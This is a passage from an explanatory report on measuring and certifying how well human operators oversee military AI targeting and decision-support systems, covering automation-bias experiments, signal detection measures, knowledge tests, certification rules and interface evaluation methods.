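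*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a far stronger connection between trust in an AI and reliance on it. Participants answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI. Some were laypeople answering science questions, and others were doctors answering questions about invented patients. After each question, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their latest trust rating correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often they switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, and at 0.50 to 0.78 with how often they switched to a wrong AI answer.

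The two sets of figures measure different things. Patton's correlations mostly compare one person with another. *Adjust for Trust* pooled everyone's answers, grouped them by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the individual variation that keeps Patton's figures low. Its participants also learned the right answer within seconds, whereas a commander may never find out whether a nominated building was a military target. Frequent trust ratings might help trainers notice when a whole group is becoming too trusting, but they are a poor basis for certifying a particular operator. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about a newer three-item scale. The scale predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but a high or low score cannot establish good judgment.

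Operators' ratings of their own awareness are also a poor measure of it. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, a popular post-mission questionnaire, operators rate how well they understood events, how much attention the events demanded and how much attention they had to spare. Green and colleagues report that these ratings predict mission performance only weakly and do not predict scores on direct questions. Critics say the questionnaire mostly measures workload. A similar scale for infantry does not predict overall mission performance. This weakness may be unavoidable, since operators who have missed something usually don't know it. American operational tests still measure awareness mostly with surveys, because they are quick and don't interrupt the test.

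### Recording what operators accept and reject

Decision-support software can log every approval and rejection without interrupting anyone. To interpret the log, testers need to know which recommendations were right, so they use planted cases or cases that experts have checked. In a hypothetical test with 200 target nominations, 180 are right and 20 are wrong. The operator approves 171 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones.

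| | Operator approves | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination is right | 171 (correctly followed) | 9 (needlessly rejected) | 180 |
| Nomination is wrong | 8 (commission errors) | 12 (errors caught) | 20 |
| Total | 179 | 21 | 200 |

The operator decided correctly 183 times out of 200, an overall accuracy of 91.5%. An operator who approved everything without looking would have scored 90%, because 10% of the nominations were wrong. The operator approved 40% of those wrong nominations. The check still helped somewhat, since only 4.5% of the approved targets were wrong. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would not know what share of wrong nominations were approved or what share of approved targets were wrong.

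The rate of agreement with the software is even less informative, because someone who approved 179 nominations at random would have the same rate as this operator. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which 16 reported overall accuracy and 8 reported agreement. They point out that neither measure shows whether people followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

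The four cells don't show why an operator approved a wrong nomination. The software's recommendation may have led them to abandon a correct judgment, or they may have been unable to recognise the error. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people therefore decide alone first, then see the advice and can revise their decision. Suppose an operator, working from the footage alone, correctly rejects 15 of 20 wrong targets. After seeing the software's recommendation, they approve 5 of those 15, along with 3 of the 5 they had misjudged. The 5 reversals are due to deference. The other 3 approvals point to a lack of skill in reading the footage, which a warning about automation bias won't fix.

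In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this method with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a previously correct estimate at a rate of about 7%.

Having operators decide before they see the software's advice may make them more careful in a test than they would be at work. Raees and Papangelis list techniques that force people to think before accepting advice among those that improved reliance. The procedure also does not match targeting work in which the software finds the building and the operator has no opinion about it beforehand. Testers could have one group decide first and another follow the normal procedure, then compare how many wrong nominations each group approves.

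Logs are hardest to interpret when supervisors intervene only to stop an attack. If the system labels a track hostile and the supervisor does nothing, the log is the same whether they checked the track and agreed or were looking elsewhere. To distinguish these cases, testers have to add eye tracking, a record of which windows the supervisor opened, or a SAGAT freeze.

### Telling good judgment from caution

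Two operators can approve different numbers of wrong nominations because one is better at recognising them, or because one rejects more nominations of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that the operator forms an impression of how strong the case for each nomination is. Right nominations seem stronger on average, but some wrong ones seem stronger than some right ones. The operator approves a nomination if its perceived strength exceeds a personal cut-off.

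If the impressions for right and wrong nominations form two bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the operator. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Testers calculate both from the share of right nominations that the operator approves (H) and the share of wrong ones (F):

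d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the centre of a standard bell curve. In the example, H is 171/180, or 95%, and z(H) is 1.645. F is 8/20, or 40%, and z(F) is −0.253. Sensitivity is therefore 1.645 + 0.253, or about 1.9, and response bias is −½ × (1.645 − 0.253), or about −0.7. Somebody who approved at random would have a sensitivity of zero, so this operator can tell right from wrong nominations to some extent. The negative bias means they lean towards approval.

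The same sensitivity can produce very different results, depending on the cut-off:

| Response bias | Right nominations approved (of 180) | Wrong nominations approved (of 20) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.16 | about 177 | about 12 | about 93% |
| −0.7 (the operator in the example) | 171 | 8 | 91.5% |
| 0 | about 149 | about 3 | about 83% |

The cut-off in the top row gives the highest accuracy this operator could reach, but the operator then approves more than half of the wrong nominations. Because 90% of nominations are right, an operator who aims only for accuracy should approve most doubtful cases. A force that grades operators on accuracy therefore encourages them to approve more wrong nominations. If commanders consider a wrong approval nine times as bad as a needless rejection, the bottom row shows the best possible cut-off, even though it is less accurate than approving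 every nomination.

A negative response bias therefore does not prove automation bias. Whether −0.7 is too lenient depends on how often the software is wrong and how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed one, and someone has to decide how much worse before the test. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits their losses into those from following advice too often or too rarely and those from failing to tell the cases apart.

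The distinction also matters for judging a training course, which can look successful when it has made operators more cautious without improving their understanding of the system. If operators move from the middle row to the bottom row after a lecture on automation bias, wrong approvals fall from 8 to 3, but rejections of right nominations rise from 9 to 31 and sensitivity doesn't change.

### Does confidence match results?

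Testers can also ask operators how sure they are of each decision. Operators are well calibrated if the decisions they call 90% certain are correct about 90% of the time. To check this, testers group the decisions by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of decisions in each group that were correct.

Suppose the operator in the example felt 99% sure of 120 decisions and got 114 of them right, which is 95%. The operator also made 60 decisions at 90% confidence and got 54 right, or 90%, and made 20 at 60% confidence and got 15 right, or 75%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 4, 0 and 15 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of decisions, is 3.9 points.

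That gap is small, but the six mistakes the operator made while 99% sure might all be approvals of wrong nominations, which would be the most important failure. Testers should therefore look separately at the operator's confidence when judging wrong nominations. Good calibration also isn't enough by itself. An operator who reported 91.5% confidence in every decision would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but those reports wouldn't help anyone decide which targets need a second look.

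Confidence can also come from the machine's support instead of the operator's own knowledge. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident while working with the AI relied on it more, while those who had been more confident when working alone relied on it less. A tester who asks about confidence only during assisted work could easily mistake confidence that comes from the machine's support for confidence that comes from the operator's knowledge.

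### How little a clean record proves

Even the right measure is imprecise with too few trials. The operator in the example approved 8 of 20 wrong nominations (40%), but with only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64% (95% confidence interval).

Suppose another operator faces 60 wrong nominations and catches every one. If the trials are independent and the true rate of wrong approvals is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the perfect record still allows a true rate that high, at 95% confidence. One wrong approval in the 60 trials would raise this limit to nearly 8%. When there are no wrong approvals, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a wrong approval, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

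Only wrong nominations count towards these totals, so if one nomination in ten is wrong, a test needs 600 nominations to get 60 trials. Raising the error rate would shorten the test, but it may make operators unusually alert.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Six operators with ten trials each also make 60 trials, but an operator who never checks the date of the footage may miss the same kind of error ten times. In the extreme case where every operator either always catches a certain error or always misses it, six clean records count as only six observations, and up to 39% of the force could still always miss the error.

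A test result is also specific to the software version the operators used. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for AI systems that require continued monitoring after deployment. If an update reduces the number of errors but introduces a new kind, 60 clean trials with the old version are little evidence that operators will recognise the new kind.

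## Training and knowledge tests

A knowledge test costs far less than a simulator trial with 600 nominations, and instructors can give it before an operator first uses the system. A good score is weak evidence of what operators check at work. A bad score is more informative, because an operator who can't say what a weapon attacks, even with time to think, is unlikely to work it out during a mission.

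### What to ask

In a test on the radar-seeking munition, operators would sort objects into those that fit the target profile and those that don't, name conditions in which the munition fails, and say which checks it doesn't perform. Questions about AI in general or the law of war wouldn't test this knowledge.

A sorting question might read:

*The munition is searching the coastal district. Which of these will it attack if they come within range? (a) The enemy's air-defence radar, transmitting from beside a clinic. (b) The same radar, switched off. (c) The harbour radar, whose pulses fall within the limits of the profile. (d) The weather station's radar, which uses a different frequency band.*

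The right answer is (a) and (c). An operator who leaves out (a) thinks the munition takes account of its surroundings. Choosing (b) suggests the operator believes it recognises the shape of a radar, when it only detects pulses. Leaving out (c) is the most dangerous mistake, because the operator assumes that "military" is part of the profile. An operator who adds (d) thinks the munition attacks every radar, and will probably be too cautious with it. Each object needs a yes or a no, so someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

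Failure conditions work better as an open question, because a list of options would remind operators of things they had forgotten:

*Name three ways in which a munition in perfect working order can dive at the wrong place.*

Good answers include an enemy crew switching off its radar during the dive, a decoy transmitter, and a hillside that reflects the pulses. An operator who writes "damaged receiver" or "flat battery" doesn't expect a munition in working order to go wrong. An operator who names only the decoy knows that the enemy can deceive the munition, but may launch it into hilly country without considering reflected pulses.

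The last item concerns checks:

*The planning team looked at a current map of medical sites this morning. The list of civilian transmitters is three months old. The munition now reports a match. For each fact, say whether the munition checked it, a person checked it today, or nobody did: (a) the pulses fit the profile; (b) the source belongs to the enemy's forces; (c) there is no known clinic beside the planned target; (d) the list of civilian transmitters is still correct.*

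The munition checked (a), a person checked (c), and nobody checked (b) or (d). Operators who think the munition checked (b) are mistaking a match for an identification. Those who think a person checked (d) are assuming a colleague did it, and if everyone assumes this, the whole team can end up relying on an old list.

A passing total score can hide a serious gap in an operator's knowledge. If 8 of 40 questions concern the target profile and the pass mark is 80%, an operator can get all 8 wrong and still pass. A separate pass mark for each subject would prevent this. The answer key also has to come from trials of the weapon. If testers never tried the munition near a harbour radar, they can't know whether option (c) is correct.

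Operators also need to be tested on questions they haven't seen before. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, a US Army guide for unit trainers, Hawley and Mares (2007) warn that a practice scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it.

### How armed forces certify operators

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system work through 12 "gunnery tables", groups of tasks that become steadily harder. Hawley and Mares describe one battalion's programme, in which new soldiers had 90 days to complete Tables I to IV, which covered basic tactics, communications and what the system can do. They then trained as crews and had to reach Table VIII within 180 days of their arrival and Table XII within 270. At each stage they needed a "Go" on every task for their position and had to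 fight a practice air battle, which rose in intensity from low to medium to high over the stages.

Table VIII qualifies a Patriot unit to deploy, according to the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*. People in the air-defence community told Hawley and Mares that it amounted to a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares agreed, since crews at that level could handle situations in which things were as they appeared, but might struggle with ambiguous ones. This leaves out the cases that matter most for someone who supervises automation, when the screen shows a missile but the object is an aircraft. Israel took much longer, requiring at least 31 months of training and unit experience before fully certifying a Patriot officer as a tactical control officer.

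The U.S. Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025) requires attack drone operators to complete an online module, 20 hours on a simulator and an 80-hour basic course, followed by a 120-hour attack course. The 1st Marine Division's *Attack Drone Operators Course* lasts 15 days and includes classroom teaching, simulator training and live flights. Leaders who plan how a unit will use the drones need only a 16-hour course, which includes threat assessment and what the systems can do.

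A Marine earns the attack-drone certificate by completing the course under a certified instructor, and the order itself sets no pass mark. It describes the skills as "platform agnostic", meaning they apply to many drone models. That makes sense for flying, since a good pilot can adapt to another airframe. Knowledge of a target profile doesn't carry over in the same way, because two drones that handle identically may recognise different things.

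U.S. Air Force examiners grade each crew position on the MQ-9, a large armed drone, against written criteria that include tactical employment and emergency procedures (U.S. Air Force, 2023). None of these public documents includes a question about what a system might mistake for a target. Outsiders can therefore count the hours and tasks required for a certificate, but can't tell whether its holder would pass the three items above.

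### Telling operators about failures or letting them meet some

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, psychologists in Berlin, tested whether operators need to see an automated aid fail or whether a warning is enough. Some participants received false diagnoses from the aid during training, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often when the aid reported no fault.

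*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The researchers later excluded one student for ignoring instructions. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had two small side tasks to keep them busy.

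All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, half of them also encountered two faults that the aid failed to report, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

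The first time the automation missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in practice. The groups were small, and these percentages correspond to about 8 people in 10 and 2 in 11, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. At the second missed fault, the gap had almost closed, to 22% against 18%. The warned group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning, but in a targeting cell such a failure could kill someone.

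The training did not help the students recognise the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of them carried out the wrong repair, and the two groups did about equally badly. The students had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of every main function. A supervisor who has practised with missing warnings may still accept a wrong label on a track, and a commander who has seen the munition chase a decoy may still not expect it to attack the harbour radar.

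In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students on a newer version of the same simulation. Before the main session, each student had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand. Half then received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the main session, rather than in training, and all of them received one at the end. Of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail, 2 (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 (about 20%) of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

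In the two groups with long sessions, students who had seen the early failure took about as long as the others. They looked at 97% of the information they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and recovered only partly, but the similar times are some reassurance for trainers who worry that showing failures will put operators off a useful system.

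Even the students who were warned but experienced no early failure of the aid did much better here than those in the 2008 experiment, where 74% followed the wrong advice. The compulsory test of manual skill may be part of the reason, since someone who can diagnose a fault without the aid can check its advice. But this is only a guess, because other features of the simulation had also changed.

Six of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant information, but five had opened all of it. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them straight afterwards and found that four of those five had apparently looked at the information without properly taking it in. Teaching operators only to open the right screens would not address this problem. Trainers could require trainees to say what a screen shows, and whether it agrees with the recommendation, before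 they accept the recommendation.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Some students still followed bad advice after every kind of training, but the right experience can reduce the number who do. However, the participants were all students, and the 2008 experiment measured the benefit within hours of the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, which a force that certifies operators for months at a time needs to know.

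Two recent studies tested instruction without exposure to failures in training. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students to classify pictures of tissue for an invented disease, with suggestions from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. They told 64 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told 52 that it was right 80% of the time, and gave 59 no figure. Students given the error figure followed fewer wrong suggestions than those given the accuracy figure, although the two figures are equivalent. A data sheet for the munition should therefore print "wrongly matches 5% of civilian radars" at least as prominently as "95%".

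A general warning also helped in a further experiment, but people who received it and worked with the flawed AI still made more errors than 78 others who classified the pictures alone, a task that was easy enough to do unaided.

Participants in the other study had received far more instruction. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In 2025 they diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Half got unaltered advice and scored 85% on average. The others got advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice.

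Twenty hours of teaching did not make these doctors immune to automation bias. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the teaching helped at all. To find out whether training helps weapon operators, a force would have to train one group with lectures alone and another with lectures and a range of realistic failures, then give both groups the same wrong recommendations some weeks later.

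### What attitude surveys can add

Researchers have also surveyed soldiers about military AI. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues describe surveys by Paul Lushenko and by Lushenko and Sparrow in which some military groups trusted AI in theory but held a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Kahn and colleagues took this as a reason to expect cadets to be optimistic about AI but discerning about its use.

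Those attitudes are sensible for a future officer, but they are weak evidence of understanding, because the questions concern AI in general and an operator has to understand one system. A cadet can believe that humans should oversee every strike and not know that the harbour radar fits the profile. Supporting oversight is also the expected answer in an armed force whose policy requires human judgment, so some respondents may give it without much thought.

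Attitudes to AI have some connection with behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. People were less likely to correct mistaken suggestions if they had more favourable attitudes to AI or if a correction took extra effort. Trainers could use a survey to identify units that are too enthusiastic about AI. But a sceptical operator who doesn't know the conditions in which the munition fails is no better than an enthusiast at judging which recommendations to doubt.

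### When a certificate should lapse

Suppose the munition's developers widen its frequency band to find a new type of military radar. The weather station's radar, which used to match 5% of the time, now matches 50%. With one military radar and three civilian ones in the district, the munition would now average 0.95 correct matches for every 0.6 wrong ones over many flights. The share of correct matches drops from about 86% to 61%. In the sorting question, the weather radar now belongs among the objects the munition may attack, and the operators who learned the old answer best will be the most confident in it.

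A new sensor can change what operators should know by detecting objects that the old one missed. An update that removes a familiar failure also changes what they should know, because they may otherwise keep rejecting recommendations that have become reliable.

Existing recertification rules depend mostly on the calendar and on changes in personnel. Patriot reload crews, who lift missile canisters onto launchers, must certify 90 days after a new member joins and every 180 days after that, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The U.S. Air Force has rules on how MQ-9 crews stay current and requalify. Such rules address the real problems of fading skills and unfamiliar teammates; the battalion in Hawley and Mares's guide called air-battle skills "highly perishable". But they wouldn't trigger a retest if the system were updated the day after an exam. The Marine Corps order for small drones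 sets no expiry date for its certificates and lists no event that requires a retest, though the Corps set up a group for drone training and standardisation in July 2026 (*Establishment of the Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group*, 2026).

Teaching people about an update doesn't guarantee that they learn it. The Army developed new Patriot software, PDB-6, to fix many of the problems found during the 2003 Iraq war. When a unit prepared to test it in 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares found that the soldiers were completing the training events without meeting the performance goals. Car owners usually get even less preparation. In their Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues note that Tesla's 2023 recall of two million vehicles added alerts through a software update, with an optional text summary and no training or certification. They recommend that organisations create and maintain qualification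 standards for what users understand.

A full exam after every minor update would be impractical for software that changes every few weeks. Testers could check the question bank against each new version to see which correct answers have changed. If any have, every certified operator would answer those questions again before using the new version; otherwise, a short notice may be enough. The question bank can't reveal a failure that nobody has thought to ask about, so a machine-learning system also needs new trials after retraining, with new questions about whatever the trials reveal.

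On this approach, an operator would need a retest after:

- a change to the target profile, the sensors or the software that classifies objects
- a change to the display that moves or removes information the operator has to check
- a move to a region with different civilian objects or terrain
- an accident or trial that reveals a new kind of failure
- a long period without using the system.

The same triggers should apply to the commander who approves targets. Operators can be briefed on an update while the commander continues to approve strikes based on what the old version could do.

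## Inspecting and trying out the interface

An operator can know a system well and still approve a wrong target because the screen hides a date or shows a misleading one. Evaluators look for such faults before full trials, while the design is still easy to change.

Take an invented screen for approving targets. The software searches drone footage for mobile missile launchers and nominates one beside a warehouse in a port. The operator sees a map with a red square, a still image and the line "Launcher 94%, 2 sources, updated 09:42". A green button approves the target with one click, while rejecting it takes three clicks and a typed reason. A second page, which the operator can open but doesn't have to, lists the sources. The screen has six faults:

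- The place names on the map are too faint to read in daylight.
- Approving is much easier than rejecting.
- "94%" is a score for how closely the image matches the target profile, but it looks like the chance that the object is a launcher.
- "Updated 09:42" is when the computer last redrew the record. The footage is two days old, and only the second page shows its date.
- The "2 sources" are the footage and an analyst's note based on the same footage.
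- The software tends to mistake refrigerated lorries for launchers, and neither page mentions this.

### Four ways to examine the screen

Four common methods would probably give these results:

| Fault | Task analysis | Expert inspection | Walkthrough | Usability session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint place names | Missed | Found | Perhaps | Found in realistic light |
| Approving easier than rejecting | Missed | Perhaps | Found | Found |
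| Unclear "94%" | Missed | Found | Perhaps | Found |
| Footage date on the second page | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Two sources, one origin | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Lorries mistaken for launchers | Partly | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In a task analysis, the evaluator first lists the decisions the operator has to make and the information each one depends on, then checks whether the screen provides that information. To decide whether the launcher is still beside the warehouse, the operator needs to know when a sensor last observed it. To decide whether it is a launcher at all, the operator needs to know what else the software might mistake for one and whether the sources are independent. The evaluator would find that the screen lacks a list of look-alikes, but would need trials of the software to learn that lorries belong on it.

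In an expert inspection, a specialist checks the letter size, contrast, labels and response times of the screen against a design standard. An unexplained percentage would probably fail, but "Updated 09:42" would pass because it is legible and labelled, and a general standard doesn't cover what the operator will assume the label means.

For a walkthrough, evaluators choose a realistic task and go through it screen by screen. At each step they ask whether an operator would know what to do next, notice the right control and understand the result. They would discover that an operator can approve the launcher without seeing the page that shows the footage date. But evaluators who know the system well may not realise how a newcomer would read "updated".

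In a usability session, operators from the intended units try out the interface, usually while thinking aloud. Six of eight might say that the drone saw the launcher at 09:42. The session is much less likely to reveal the problem with the sources, because an operator who accepts "2 sources" without question can finish the task without trouble. It will also miss the problem with the lorries if every practice case contains a real launcher.

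Small sessions are good at finding common misreadings but often miss rarer ones. If 30% of operators would misread a label, the chance that at least one of eight participants misreads it is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. If only 5% would misread it, the chance drops to about 34%. A misreading that affects one operator in 20 still matters when a whole force uses the screen every day.

### The Army's test procedure

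The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 01-1-059A Soldier-Computer Interface* (2015) combines several of these methods. A trained operator takes a human-factors engineer through the system and explains each step, while the engineer checks the system against checklists and takes measurements. Many of the checks and measurements are physical. The engineer's kit includes a light meter, a ruler and a torque gauge, and the sample checklists cover desk height and armrests. The procedure also sets time limits of 2 seconds for displaying an error message and 10 seconds for answering a complex query.

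Soldiers then carry out a simulated mission that includes the worst conditions they are likely to face, and answer questions about the system afterwards. These soldiers should resemble the system's future users in training, rank and body size. According to the procedure, a complete analysis requires watching operators perform such a mission. But the engineer may drop the simulation if the software isn't ready or the cost is too high, which would leave the checklists, the walkthrough and the soldiers' opinions.

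Evaluators must also define what counts as an error in the simulation. If they count only wrong key presses and missed steps, they will record no error when an operator quickly but wrongly approves a refrigerated lorry as a target.

The procedure is more useful once the engineer has found a fault. The engineer then estimates what kind of error the fault could cause, how likely that error is, whether the operator would notice and correct it, and whether it would lead to other errors. If the footage date were hidden, the operator would be unlikely to notice and correct the resulting error, since nothing on the screen would show that the launcher had left.

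The engineer then classifies the problem as a "deficiency" or a less serious "shortcoming". To be a deficiency, it must create a hazard, seriously impair operations or threaten serious damage. It must also be likely to recur, require a design change and be something "not anticipated in equipment of this type". Read literally, this last condition oddly excludes faults that are common in such equipment. If most targeting screens hide the age of their footage, the engineer would have to call that fault a shortcoming.

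More recent Pentagon guidance deals with AI directly. In 2024, the Department of Defense's AI office issued an advisory framework for testing how people use AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since that December, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For tests during development, the 2025 DoD guidebook lists human-machine teaming, emergent behaviour and calibrated trust, partly because late discoveries lead to expensive rework. The Army's checklists of desks, displays and delays can't measure calibrated trust. Evaluators would have to find out whether operators rely on a nomination marked 94% more than on one marked 60%, and whether the software's record justifies the difference.

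### Human Readiness Levels

A programme manager who receives a long list of interface faults may not know whether the system is nearly ready or years away. The Human Readiness Levels scale rates that readiness from 1 to 9. It is modelled on the Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s to track how mature a technology is. The Pentagon adopted the human scale in August 2025, as its research and engineering office reports in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025).

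A system's rating is the last level at which the evaluators can answer yes to all of that level's questions. Levels 1 to 3 cover research on the users and the requirements that follow from it. At level 4, designers test ideas in the laboratory. By level 5, users from outside the design team must have tried a prototype in simulations of parts of the mission. Levels 6 to 8 require increasingly realistic tests of the whole system, and level 9 means that people use it successfully in the field while someone monitors how they perform. A system at technology level 7 and human level 2 would work well as a machine, but it might not have been tried by anyone outside the design team.

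*Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield) describes how the US Army applied the scale to an app that forward soldiers use to send and receive artillery messages. The handheld version was already in the field. When the Army planned a version for vehicles, the evaluators started again at level 1 because the hardware and the soldiers' tasks would be different. It would be sensible to do the same when existing targeting software is given to a new kind of unit.

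The evaluators set a target of 85%, which Handley and colleagues explain as the share of trained soldiers who should complete a critical task at the first attempt. In the latest usability test, however, they counted a task as a failure when fewer than 85% of soldiers rated it 3 or 4 out of 4 for ease of use. Thirteen issues missed the target. For example, some soldiers couldn't find out how to save a frequently used message as a favourite.

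Ease of use is a reasonable goal for a messaging app, but it would be a poor measure of the invented approval screen, where the easiest action is to approve. The app's sample scenario has a similar limit. A soldier enters a target, and the message goes out once the software has checked that the entries are complete and follow the rules, but a message that passes these checks can still describe the wrong object.

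During an exercise with the handheld version, soldiers were unable to set up the lists that route messages to other units. The evaluators' own analysis had left out this task, and neither the training nor their scenario had covered it. The evaluators then added it to the scenario.

*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) applies the scale to AI, where ratings will be hardest to keep current. Like an operator's certificate, a rating can go out of date when developers retrain the software, even if the screen looks the same.

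### What a system can show about itself

Usability methods help evaluators judge what is on a screen, but designers also need to decide what to put there. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for this in 2014, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. It has three levels, which correspond to Endsley's perceiving, comprehending and projecting:

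| Level | What the system shows | On the invented screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing or proposing | "Nominating one launcher beside the warehouse" |
| 2 | Why | "Length and outline match; launchers used this port last week" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Likely to move after dark; could be a lorry" |

A display doesn't always need all three. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, notes that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

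The experiment most favourable to the model is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students directed uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second, and the student chose between them. Every student worked with three versions of the display. In each block of eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong in three. The figures that Bhaskara reports give these results:

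| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The extra information didn't slow the students down or increase the workload they reported. Showing reasons alone helped with both right and wrong recommendations, and adding uncertainty helped further, mostly in rejecting wrong ones. But people have a strong incentive to check an agent that is wrong three times in eight, and no force would knowingly buy targeting software with that error rate.

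In a follow-up with a slightly different display, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) again found that participants performed best when given the most information, with no rise in workload, although decisions took longer. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) summarises another experiment, which used SAGAT-style freeze questions. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot's reasons better and predicted its next state more accurately when the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its reasons. Workload did not differ between displays.

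Users don't necessarily like the display that helps them most. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar vehicle-management interface and found that users performed better when the display included uncertainty, but appeared to find it less usable. A buyer who chose between the displays on usability ratings would have picked the one that users performed worse with.

### Do explanations make wrong advice more convincing?

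An explanation gives the operator something to check, but it also makes a recommendation look well founded. The invented screen could accurately show that the object's length and outline match a launcher's. Those reasons would apply equally to a refrigerated lorry, but an operator who read them might be less inclined to look further.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) provides some of the best evidence for this worry. 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. The software recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time. For 100 missions, the display showed little more than how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other 100, it also showed which vehicle the software rated higher on each factor, and how it had adjusted the figures for conditions such as rain.

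With the fuller display, the students accepted more correct recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They trusted the software more and rated it more usable. But they did not reject more of the wrong recommendations, even though the fuller display contained the evidence against them. For instance, if the software had failed to account for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph.

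The students' sensitivity (d′) still improved, so a good overall result can conceal this problem. Suppose that operators approve 80% of correct nominations and 40% of incorrect ones, and that an explanation raises the first figure to 88% without changing the second. Their sensitivity rises from about 1.1 to 1.4, and their response bias moves further towards approval, from about −0.3 to −0.5. The explanation helps a force that is mainly worried about missing targets, but people near a wrongly nominated building are no safer, because operators still approve 40% of incorrect nominations.

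Earlier findings are mixed. The 2024 article cites two studies in which explanations produced a similar bias towards agreeing, and a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. It also cites studies of experts, including soldiers and nuclear plant operators, in more realistic settings. These studies generally found that explanations improved performance.

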